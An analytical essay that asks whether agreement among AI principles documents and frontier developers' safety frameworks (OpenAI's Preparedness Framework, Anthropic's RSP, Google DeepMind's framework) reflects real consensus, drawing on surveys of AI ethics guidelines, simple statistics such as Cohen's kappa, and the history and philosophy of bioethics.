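# Whether agreement among AI principles documents is real consensus, tested against the history of bioethics

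## The question and the documents it concerns

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Each has published a policy for keeping those models from causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Both companies describe dangerous abilities in advance, test new models for them, and call for stronger safeguards once a model has one. In these general terms, the two companies seem to agree.

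OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or some other response. A model reaches this one if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems with no human involved, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then released Astra on September 3 with a Critical rating, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

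Suppose Anthropic had trained the same model. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns hacking, so no level of hacking skill alone would have put Astra over a threshold, though Astra might have crossed one on other grounds.

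Anthropic does pay attention to hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on one of the company's regular risk assessments, notes that cyberattack drove more of the changes than anything else, though it has no chapter or threshold in the assessment. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's account of its tests on an earlier model, covers cybersecurity separately from the tests that belong to the RSP. Anthropic kept that model from general release, and a reader commenting on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card's statement that this decision did not stem from RSP requirements. So the two companies may well share the worry, but they do not share a published rule about it.

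The question is what we can infer about agreement when documents name the same values or follow the same outline. The writers may want the same things done, they may have picked words broad enough to cover quite different conduct, or they may have borrowed from one another. Some borrowing certainly took place. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which dangers to track, and notes that its own internal reports parallel Anthropic's. People often copy what has persuaded them, so agreement that comes from borrowing need not be shallow, but similar documents are weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if the writers had worked independently.

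Bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine and in research on people, is a useful test because it had a shared list of principles before AI did. People in the field have shared that short list for almost half a century, long enough to check how they used it.

### The documents

An AI principles document is a published statement of general values for building or using AI. Governments, companies, professional bodies and research institutes all write them. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a set in 2019, and UNESCO followed in 2021. A typical document names a handful of values, such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability, with a sentence or a few paragraphs on each. The governments that adopted the OECD's text agreed, for example, that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks.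 It is hard to imagine a government refusing to sign that, but it is unclear what the signatories have agreed to until somebody decides which risks are unreasonable.

Bioethics has both detailed codes, such as the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki on research with human participants, and short lists of principles. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission drew up in the late 1970s, lists three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their 1979 book *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, proposed four for medicine as a whole: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. Reasoning about cases from a list like this is called principlism, a word two of its critics coined.

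A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI.

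In September 2026, Anthropic applied the RSP's thresholds to its model Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model met one threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model did not meet the next threshold, because it could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

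Developers revise these policies often. The RSP has gone through nine versions in under three years. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as Astra neared the Critical level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Any comparison between developers therefore compares particular versions and can go out of date within months.

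### Principles, rules, commitments and laws

A principle names something that counts for or against an act, without settling what to do. Respect for autonomy is a principle in medicine, and "AI systems should be safe" is one in AI. A rule requires, forbids or permits a particular act by particular people at a particular time. For example, respect for autonomy leads to the medical rule that researchers must explain a study's risks to competent adults and obtain their consent before enrolling them. An outsider can check whether a researcher followed that rule far more easily than whether the researcher respected a participant's autonomy.

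OpenAI's framework contains an example of a rule for AI. Once a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, which is below Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that meet a set standard before it offers the model outside the company. Unlike the statement that AI should be safe, this rule specifies a trigger, a required act and a deadline.

A commitment is a party's promise to do something or follow a rule. Some American universities have promised to apply the federal rules on consent even to studies the federal government does not fund. Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The wording of a rule does not show whether anyone has committed to following it. For each threshold in the RSP, Anthropic deliberately separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It states that it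 cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It promises to grade itself publicly on these goals but describes them as "not hard commitments".

A sentence in the RSP might be a promise, a target or advice to other companies. This matters when comparing documents, because two developers could publish the same sentence and be bound by it to quite different degrees.

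A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can enforce it. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule require informed consent in most research on people that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and an institution that ignores them can lose its funding. For AI, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

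Both companies keep their response to the law separate from their own policy. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its ordinary sense, and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The two OpenAI documents cover different dangers. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories the company tracks under the Preparedness Framework. If two developers' legal documents look alike, the simplest explanation is that both companies were responding to the same law.

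### Values and procedures need separate tests

Google has both an AI principles document and a frontier safety framework, which makes the difference easy to see. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as "a set of protocols" and says it enables innovation consistent with Google's AI Principles. The Principles state values, while the framework sets out a procedure for describing the levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, testing for them, planning safeguards, and involving outsiders where appropriate.

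Evidence about one kind of document therefore does little to show whether agreement in the other is real. For AI principles documents, the question is whether parties that name fairness or safety require the same acts. For frameworks, the question is whether the same model would cross a threshold at each company and whether the companies would then respond in the same way. Two developers could endorse identical principles but run different procedures, or run identical procedures for different reasons, one because it fears a disaster and the other because it fears a lawsuit.

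The division is imperfect because, where a decision has to be made, the procedures rely on words as open to interpretation as those in any list of values. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Anthropic wants a "strong argument" that a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and it admits that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like.

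Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, has a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This threshold is based on how much harm would probably follow, whereas OpenAI's is based on what the model can do to a well-defended system. Astra might meet both, but nobody could establish that from the documents alone.

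### Who relies on the answer

The frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. If developers agree about what is dangerous and what to do about it, a regulator can write the shared rule into law and hold everyone to it. But if they agree only that a developer should have a framework, a law requiring each company to write and follow one will enforce several different standards chosen by the companies themselves.

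An employee who suspects that something has gone wrong needs a rule to point to. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously, and Anthropic (2026) has also opened a channel for informal questions about whether something might be a breach. How useful these channels are depends on what the policy requires. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and its remedy included lengthening the interval to six months. An employee could have spotted that breach by checking the dates. It is much harder to complain that an argument for safety was not "strong", and the person receiving the complaint may just disagree.

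Other people have relied on these documents when making decisions, though they could not enforce them. In the original RSP, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped its promise to meet its safety standard regardless of what rivals did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who read the earlier policy correctly but took it as a fixed rule would have been wrong about how long it would last.

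A more basic problem for a citizen comparing companies is that their ratings may not be comparable. After OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, praised the company for disclosing so much. It also observed that OpenAI had defined the threshold, designed the scale and carried out the assessment, so nobody outside the company could tell whether "Critical" matched any level another developer used.

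## How convergence among AI principles was measured

The belief that AI principles documents agree comes largely from surveys. Researchers collected the documents, marked the passages that stated a value, sorted those passages into groups, and counted how many documents had a passage in each group. The main surveys appeared between 2018 and 2023, and many of the documents they covered date from 2017 to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. The surveys are now dated, but people still cite them as evidence of a global consensus.

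Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the studies comparing AI principles documents, explained the motive in an interview with the Berkman Klein Center (2020), a research centre at Harvard. In early 2018, Fjeld seemed to hear about a new set of principles every other day. Some of the vocabulary kept recurring, which led Fjeld to ask, "but how similar was it really?"

### The survey of 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) carried out what was for several years the largest of these surveys. No library catalogue covers such documents, so the researchers searched in several ways. They found 27 documents through four web pages that already listed AI guidelines. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed up to 200 results for each, which added 28. The texts and reference lists of these documents led them to another 17, and they found a final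 12 by watching for new ones until April 23, 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or something close to it in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

The next step was coding, which means attaching short labels to passages of text. One researcher went through all 84 documents and attached 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the labels into thirteen clusters, guided by existing literature on ethics, and folded two of these into others that seemed close in meaning, which left eleven.

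| Cluster | Documents (of 84) | Share | Examples of the labels in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | non-bias, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
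| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

No cluster appeared in all 84 documents. The first five each appeared in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues therefore described an emerging convergence.

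They also reported that the documents diverged in four respects, a finding that gets much less attention than the convergence. First, the documents' writers interpreted the same principle differently. Some took justice to mean removing bias from data, and others took it to mean a right to challenge a decision or fair access to AI itself. Second, they gave different reasons for caring about a principle. Most valued transparency as a way to reduce harm, but some wanted it for legal reasons, to win trust, or because they connected it with democracy. Third, they applied the principles to different people and subjects. Some held developers or designers responsible for what AI does, while others named institutions or the whole industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

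Finally, the documents differed on how to put the principles into practice. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups proposing audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The count for transparency treats these proposals the same, although an audit would require a company to open its systems to an outsider and a technical solution could be an explanation tool the company builds itself.

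Some of the recommendations conflict. Developers who want to remove bias may need larger and more varied collections of personal data, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should take priority in such a conflict or who should enforce that decision. Advice about trust also conflicted. Several issuers, especially companies, wanted the public to trust AI more, while one guideline warned against trusting it too much.

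### What random choice would produce

How hard it is for a cluster to appear in more than half of the documents depends on how many clusters a typical document covers. The following arithmetic illustrates this and is not part of the published survey.

The eleven counts in the table add up to 444. With 84 documents and 11 clusters, the coders could have recorded at most 84 × 11 = 924 matches, so they recorded 48% of the possible total. The average document covered 5.3 of the 11 clusters. If the writers had covered the same number of clusters but picked them at random, each cluster would have appeared in about 48% of the documents, or roughly 40 of the 84.

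Transparency appeared in 73 documents, far more than chance could explain. Privacy appeared in 47. If every document had a 48% chance of covering each cluster, any given cluster would reach 47 or more about one time in eleven, so one such result among eleven clusters would be no surprise. Privacy passed the test of appearing in more than half the documents, but its count is weak evidence that the writers preferred it to the other ten clusters. Beneficence appeared almost exactly as often as expected from random choice, and solidarity appeared so much less often that the writers clearly did have preferences.

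This calculation understates agreement in one way, because it assumes that the writers all chose from the same eleven clusters. The coders built those clusters from what they found in the documents, but the writers could also have named obedience, national strength or profit. If they had chosen at random from 100 conceivable values, each value would have appeared in only about 5% of documents, and even sustainability's 17% would be well above chance. So the documents are not random lists, but appearing in "more than half" of them is weak evidence of agreement when a survey has only eleven categories.

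### How the categories affect the result

Jobin and colleagues put more than a dozen labels under justice and fairness but only one under dignity. A broad category matches more documents than a narrow one, and merging two categories creates one that matches at least as many documents as either did alone. A research team can therefore measure more agreement in the same documents by using broader categories.

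*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and grouped 47 principles under eight broad themes. A later survey, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), lists how often each theme appeared. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and transparency and explainability in 94%. Safety and security appeared in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values each in 69%.

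This is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks next to the larger survey, where no principle was universal. The average document covered nearly seven of the eight themes, so by the same calculation as before, random choice among them would put each theme in about 86% of the documents. Selection probably raised the coverage too, since Fjeld and colleagues left out documents about a single application of AI, such as facial recognition, and there is less reason to cover every value in a document with a narrow subject.

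Privacy shows how much the results depend on these choices, because four surveys of much the same wave of documents reported different rates for it. Privacy appeared in 56% of documents in the first survey and 97% in Fjeld's. Thilo Hagendorff found it in 77% of the 22 guidelines he examined in 2020. Corrêa and colleagues found 137 descriptions of it in 200 documents, or about 69%.

The number of principles also varies, mainly because some teams divided their categories more finely than others. Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, counted principles in 27 academic papers rather than in the guidelines themselves and found 21. They counted fairness (14 papers) separately from justice (7 papers), and explainability separately from transparency. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) has only four principles: reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. It is based on AI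 guidelines and on model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models.

#### A template from medicine

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues wrote *AI4People* (2018) to offer a short list of principles that people could adopt. They started with 47 principles from six documents, according to a table of earlier reviews in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), and reduced them to five. Four were the principles of bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth was explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is answerable for it. Floridi and Cowls presented the same five as a unified framework in 2019.

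AI ethics and bioethics have similar lists of principles partly because scholars sorted the AI principles into the categories of bioethics. The coders in the survey of 84 documents did this too, though less openly. They filed a company's promise of "security" under non-maleficence, a term from medical ethics, even if the company never used the term. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that people thinking about AI arrived at the principles of medical ethics independently.

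#### What the guidelines left out

Hagendorff was more interested in what the guidelines omitted. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of their survey, Hagendorff found too little attention to labour rights and unemployment, military AI, disinformation, election interference, and the misuse of systems that also have harmless uses. The guidelines also had little on long-term risks, such as those from AI with general human-level ability. Only 9% explained technically how to implement the values they endorsed, and some were no more than 500 words.

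It is easier to agree on a list of principles if everyone leaves out the most contentious subjects, and a count of shared principles does not show these omissions. Several of the missing subjects are the ones that frontier safety frameworks exist to handle, so the counts are weak evidence of whether developers agree about those.

#### The survey of 200 documents

Corrêa and colleagues thought earlier samples were too small and too dependent on well-known documents. They combined two existing online collections, searched for more, and assembled 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Team members each read a share of the documents, and then one person reviewed all the results to keep the coding consistent. They gave an idea its own category if more than ten documents cited it and it would not fit into another category without changing that category's description. This produced 17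 categories.

Their five most common groups, which closely matched those of the earlier surveys, were transparency, justice, privacy, accountability, and reliability and safety (78%). The team gave its readers a starting list of principles taken from those surveys, which weakens the match as confirmation. Some groups were also very broad. One combined freedom and autonomy with "technological sovereignty", so the team counted a person's right to make their own decisions and a state's wish to produce its own technology as the same principle.

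Corrêa and colleagues published their whole dataset, so a sceptic can regroup the categories and see how the totals change. They also printed some of the definitions side by side. In one document fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for everybody, and in another it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A firm could satisfy the second definition without doing anything about the first.

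Details get lost as one review builds on another. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* pooled several of these surveys, but listed only the five most common principles from Jobin and colleagues' survey of 84 documents. It then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity, saying that none of the studies had explicitly mentioned them. Jobin and colleagues had found all three, in 14, 13 and 6 documents respectively. Anyone who reads only the later summary will see more agreement than the original researchers did.

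### Documents that copy one another

Like the frontier developers, the writers of AI principles documents knew one another's work. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 documents by following references in the others. Their list includes two editions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, three reports from the research institute AI Now, and two documents each from IBM, Microsoft and Intel. It also includes *AI4People*, which condensed six earlier documents. Effy Vayena was an author of both *AI4People* and the survey that included it. This overlap is not improper, since the field was small and people worked on several things at once, but it means the 84 documents are not 84 independent pieces of evidence.

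If writers borrow from each other even a little, a bigger survey of the same kind adds hardly any information. Statisticians estimate this effect with a standard formula. If any two documents' choices have a correlation of r, then n documents carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. If r were 0.1, a weak correlation chosen purely for illustration, the 84 documents would carry about as much information as 9 independent ones. A sample of 200 would be equivalent to about 9.6, and no sample, however large, could exceed 10.

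Scholars also borrow from guidelines written in other countries. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of Chinese academic papers, found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of these cited European guidelines, and only 26% cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics came up in 37 papers, compared with 21 for the most cited Chinese government text. Chinese scholars who use the same terms as Europeans may have reached the same conclusions independently or drawn on the same documents.

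The writers also came from a small part of the world. American and British issuers produced 34 of the 84 documents, and European Union institutions and member states produced another 19. No African or South American country had a document of its own in the sample, and neither did China. The sample of 200 documents collected by Corrêa and colleagues was similarly concentrated, with 58 from the United States, 24 from Britain, 11 from China, one from India and one from the whole of Africa. They suspect that their own languages and search methods were partly responsible, and note that 17 of the 55 African Union members had laws on privacy and data protection, which a search for AI guidelines would miss. People in the missing countries may well share the values on the list, but neither survey can establish that.

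*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compared national AI strategies with regional ones. Within the European Union, the strategies aligned strongly on regulatory and economic goals but diverged on human-centred principles. One would expect the opposite if everyone agreed on values and disagreed only about practical details. Countries can apparently want similar regulation while describing their values differently.

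### Privacy and fairness in China and Europe

Fjeld and colleagues suggested that their eight themes might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) set out to challenge such conclusions by comparing eight principles from a Chinese national committee on AI governance with seven requirements from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Both lists include privacy, fairness and safety, so a coder using any of the schemes above would have recorded agreement on all three.

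Privacy means different things in the two lists. Fung and Etienne read the European text as protecting a person's data from both companies and the state. The Chinese principle is aimed at private companies and malicious actors, and the state keeps full access. If police wanted to search a health app's records, anyone applying the European principle would have to ask whether the search was justified, while the Chinese principle would give them no reason to object.

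The two groups also described fairness differently. The European group was concerned with discrimination against people in groups defined, for example, by gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese committee called for upgrading all industries, reducing disparities between regions, and preventing monopolies over data. A hiring system that rejected qualified women would plainly violate the European version, but it is much less clear that it would violate those parts of the Chinese one, although the Chinese text also asks developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible".

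A count of topics also cannot detect the difference between requirements and aims. The European group required that AI be fair and its processes transparent, while the Chinese committee set aims, such as continuously improving transparency. A developer can fail to meet a requirement today, but it is hard to say when a developer has failed to improve continuously.

Fung and Etienne trace these differences to Confucian ideas of virtuous government on one side, and to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarian rule on the other. But they note that Japan, which they describe as culturally similar, has low trust in its government, so a Confucian tradition alone cannot explain a willingness to let the state see personal data. Their explanation is therefore less certain than the differences they found in the texts.

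The disagreement is only partial. Fung and Etienne describe China's rules on how companies handle personal data as strict, and European law is strict too. A business operating in both places might have many similar obligations to its customers. The shared word covers real agreement about companies and serious disagreement about governments, and the surveys recorded both under the same heading.

### The case for taking the counts seriously

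The surveys still provide some evidence of agreement. Transparency scored far above the random level, and several teams with different samples found nearly the same values at the top. Companies and governments, which often have opposing interests, issued similar numbers of the documents. In the data of Corrêa and colleagues, the five leading principles were the same in North America and Europe, and the Asian list differed by only one, with beneficence and non-maleficence in fifth place and accountability sixth. Copying does not fully explain this agreement, because a government that borrows a list still has to decide that it can accept every item.

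The counts are some evidence of agreement, but how strong depends on how likely the same counts would be if the writers did not agree about conduct. Brent Mittelstadt and Jess Whittlestone were among those who argued in 2019 that principles this general leave practical disputes unsettled. If they are right, writers who disagree about what to do will still produce matching lists. To use invented numbers, if a shared list is 95% likely when the writers agree about conduct and 80% likely when they share only a vocabulary, someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should move from 50% to about 54% on seeing the list. The update will be small whenever the list is about as likely under both explanations.

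The most cited principles also changed from year to year, which the totals don't show. In the sample of 200, transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014. Accountability was the leading concern in 2017, but transparency had overtaken it by 2018. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that news events, such as the scandal in which the firm Cambridge Analytica used people's personal data for political advertising, may explain some of these changes. If so, the counts partly reflect what worried people in a given year.

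Evidence that people use the principles at work would be the strongest support for the lists. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) applied the same method of coding and counting to 40,079 configuration files, in which software developers set up and instruct AI coding agents. It found at least one statement related to ethics in 39.4% of them, a fair share for files that aren't written to impress the public. However, most of the statements concerned only four principles. In the more technical kinds of file, such as settings, the statements were mainly about privacy and security, accountability, and reliability and safety. Fairness did not appear in these files at all, though it was in every one of Fjeld's 36 documents. The type of file probably explains part of this, because a settings file is better suited to blocking an agent from reading passwords than to explaining how to treat people fairly.

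## What would count as real consensus

The surveys measured how often documents name the same values, which is only one of at least four things that people call agreement.

Parties agree in words when they name the same principles. They agree on rules when they require and forbid the same acts, and agree which principle takes priority when two conflict. They agree on verdicts when they reach the same decision on the same case. They agree in conduct when they follow the shared rule even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

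One of these kinds of agreement often occurs without the others. Two hospitals may agree in words, both promising to respect their patients' autonomy, but have different rules. One requires doctors to tell a patient about a terminal illness, while the other lets the family decide whether the patient is told. Two software companies may both refuse to sell face recognition to the police, one citing privacy and the other citing fairness because the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people. Somebody coding their statements would find no principle in common, although both companies forbid the same sale.

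Agreeing on rules is also different from agreeing on verdicts. Suppose two committees both require consent forms that an ordinary adult can understand, but disagree about whether a twelve-page form meets that requirement. One approves it and the other sends it back. Or suppose two committees reject the same drug trial, one because the researchers would pay participants too much and the other because the trial is too small to show anything. They would disagree about a larger trial with the same payments.

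Agreement in conduct requires a rule to follow, but the rule can be unwritten. Two rival newspapers may both hold back news of a kidnapping while the hostage is in danger, though neither has a policy on it and each loses readers by waiting. The editors might give different reasons, and might disagree about a harder case, such as a hostage held for years. Conversely, two companies can publish the same promise to have outsiders test every model, and agree that a particular model needs testing, but one may still skip the tests when it hears that a rival is about to launch.

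| Agreement in | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The published texts | A coder's broad category that covers different terms |
| Rules | Texts or settled practices that specify who must do what and when, and which value gives way in a conflict | The same value in both lists |
| Verdicts | Decisions the parties make separately on the same cases, compared with what chance would produce | Similar rates of approval |
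| Conduct | Records of what each party did when keeping the rule cost it money, time or position | Compliance when it cost nothing |

OpenAI's delay of parts of Astra's development and release is some evidence about conduct, but it involves only one company following its own policy. Agreement in conduct would require a second company to accept a similar setback to follow the same rule.

### Measuring agreement in verdicts

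Verdicts are easy to measure badly. Suppose two research ethics committees, bodies that must approve a study on people before it starts, endorse the same principles. Each reviews the same 100 proposals without consulting the other, and each approves 80. They both approve 65 and both reject 5. (These numbers are invented, though researchers have compared real committees too.)

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
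|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Committee A approved 80 proposals and B approved 65 of those, so B rejected the other 15. The same subtraction shows that A rejected 15 of the proposals B approved.

The committees gave the same answer on 65 + 5 = 70 proposals, so their raw agreement is 70%. But two committees that each approve 80% of proposals will often agree by chance. If each ignored the content of the proposals and independently approved each one with a probability of 80%, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the proposals and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time.

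Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06

The denominator is the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement, here 32 percentage points. The numerator is the amount by which the committees' agreement exceeded chance, here 2 points. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

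A researcher could learn almost nothing about one committee's decision from the other's. Committee B approved 81% of the proposals that A approved and 75% of those that A rejected. Even this small difference could be due to chance. If each committee had chosen its 20 rejections at random, they would have rejected at least 5 of the same proposals about 36% of the time. Someone who compared only their stated principles and approval rates would have thought the committees were nearly identical.

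Kappa depends heavily on how often the parties say yes. If each committee had approved 50 proposals and they had again agreed on 70, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.40. If each had approved 98 and rejected a different two, they would have agreed on 96% of the proposals, yet kappa would have been slightly below zero. It would be misleading to say that those committees disagree about research in general, since they accept nearly all the same studies and disagree only about which ones to stop. It is therefore best to report both kappa and the percentage agreement.

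A low kappa also doesn't show why the committees disagree. They may have different rules, judge the facts differently under the same rules, or be inconsistent. Giving a committee some proposals it has already reviewed, without warning, can test for inconsistency. If it agrees with its own earlier decisions no more often than with the other committee's, the low kappa is poor evidence that the two committees hold different views.

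The equivalent test for frontier developers would be to give several of them the same models and test results, and ask each separately which thresholds the models had crossed. The comparison of how OpenAI and Anthropic would treat Astra was a version of this test, but it covered only one case and relied only on the published texts.

### Sharing a word while disagreeing about its use

Each of the two hospitals that disagree about terminal diagnoses might insist that its own practice is what respect for autonomy really means. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes like this never end, even though both sides have respectable arguments. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life.

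To explain how this can happen, Gallie imagined a sport a little like skittles, with no points or judges, in which "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call their team the champions and try to persuade everyone else. No general principle can settle the dispute, because every throw has some speed, direction and spin, and the supporters disagree about how much each should count.

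Under the first five of Gallie's seven conditions, a concept of this kind must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and what counts as achieving it must be open to unpredictable change as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others use the word differently, and must partly understand why.

A simple confusion over a word's meaning could meet all five of these conditions, since people sometimes argue at length before noticing that they mean different things by it. Gallie therefore added two more. All sides must trace their use of the word to a common model whose authority they accept, as rival democrats do when they claim to continue the same long tradition of revolts against inequality. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or develop that model.

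Fairness in AI easily meets the conditions about approval, complexity, ranking and change, but it is less clear that it meets the others. A document that gives fairness a sentence or two has little room to answer rival definitions. The European expert group and the Chinese committee, which described fairness so differently, may not have been continuing the same tradition. If they weren't, they were using one word for two concepts, and could clear up that part of the dispute by using two words. But their texts overlap, so the dispute is probably partly about a shared concept and partly a confusion between two.

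Gallie's account gives a reason not to infer bad faith from lasting disagreement. In his view, an argument can give a waverer good reason to change sides even if it leaves committed opponents unmoved. He also hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would treat their rivals as useful critics, although he admitted that some might give up on persuasion and try to crush them. Parties who share a contested concept agree that the question matters and that certain considerations bear on it, but they have not agreed on an answer.

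In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) drew a related distinction, which he credited to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between a concept and the competing conceptions of it. Rawls observed that people with different theories of justice can all accept that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because the ideas of an arbitrary distinction and a proper balance are "left open for each to interpret". Rawls wrote that separating the concept from its conceptions "settles no important questions". Google DeepMind's requirement that the remaining risk be "acceptable" is just as open to interpretation.

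Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, developed the distinction in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. In his example, a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly probably has some examples in mind, but he does not mean only those. If a child later convinces him that something he had thought fair was unfair, his instruction already covered it. On this view, a general word can set a real standard, which people can try and fail to meet. Dworkin was defending the broad clauses of the US Constitution, such as the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. He argued that judges can apply that ban only by deciding for themselves what is cruel.

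This is the best defence of general principles, but AI principles documents may not meet its conditions. Dworkin supposed that people who share a concept of unfairness already agree about a great many standard cases, which they use as benchmarks for harder ones, so even a shared concept requires some agreement about how cases should be decided. The Constitution also has courts that choose between conceptions and bind everyone to the choice. If no one does this for a list of AI principles, each signatory decides for itself what they require of it.

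### Agreeing for different reasons

Parties can disagree about deep questions and still firmly agree about what to do. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes how this might work in a democracy whose citizens have conflicting religions and philosophies. In its main example, one group supports the basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration. A second supports them because of a general moral theory such as Kant's or Mill's. A third has no wider theory behind its support, and thinks the political values involved are normally weighty enough by themselves. All three accept the same principles, each on moral grounds.

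Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it is in its interest. The standard example is a treaty between hostile states. Another is religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant. The test is whether the parties would keep supporting the arrangement if they gained the power to do without it.

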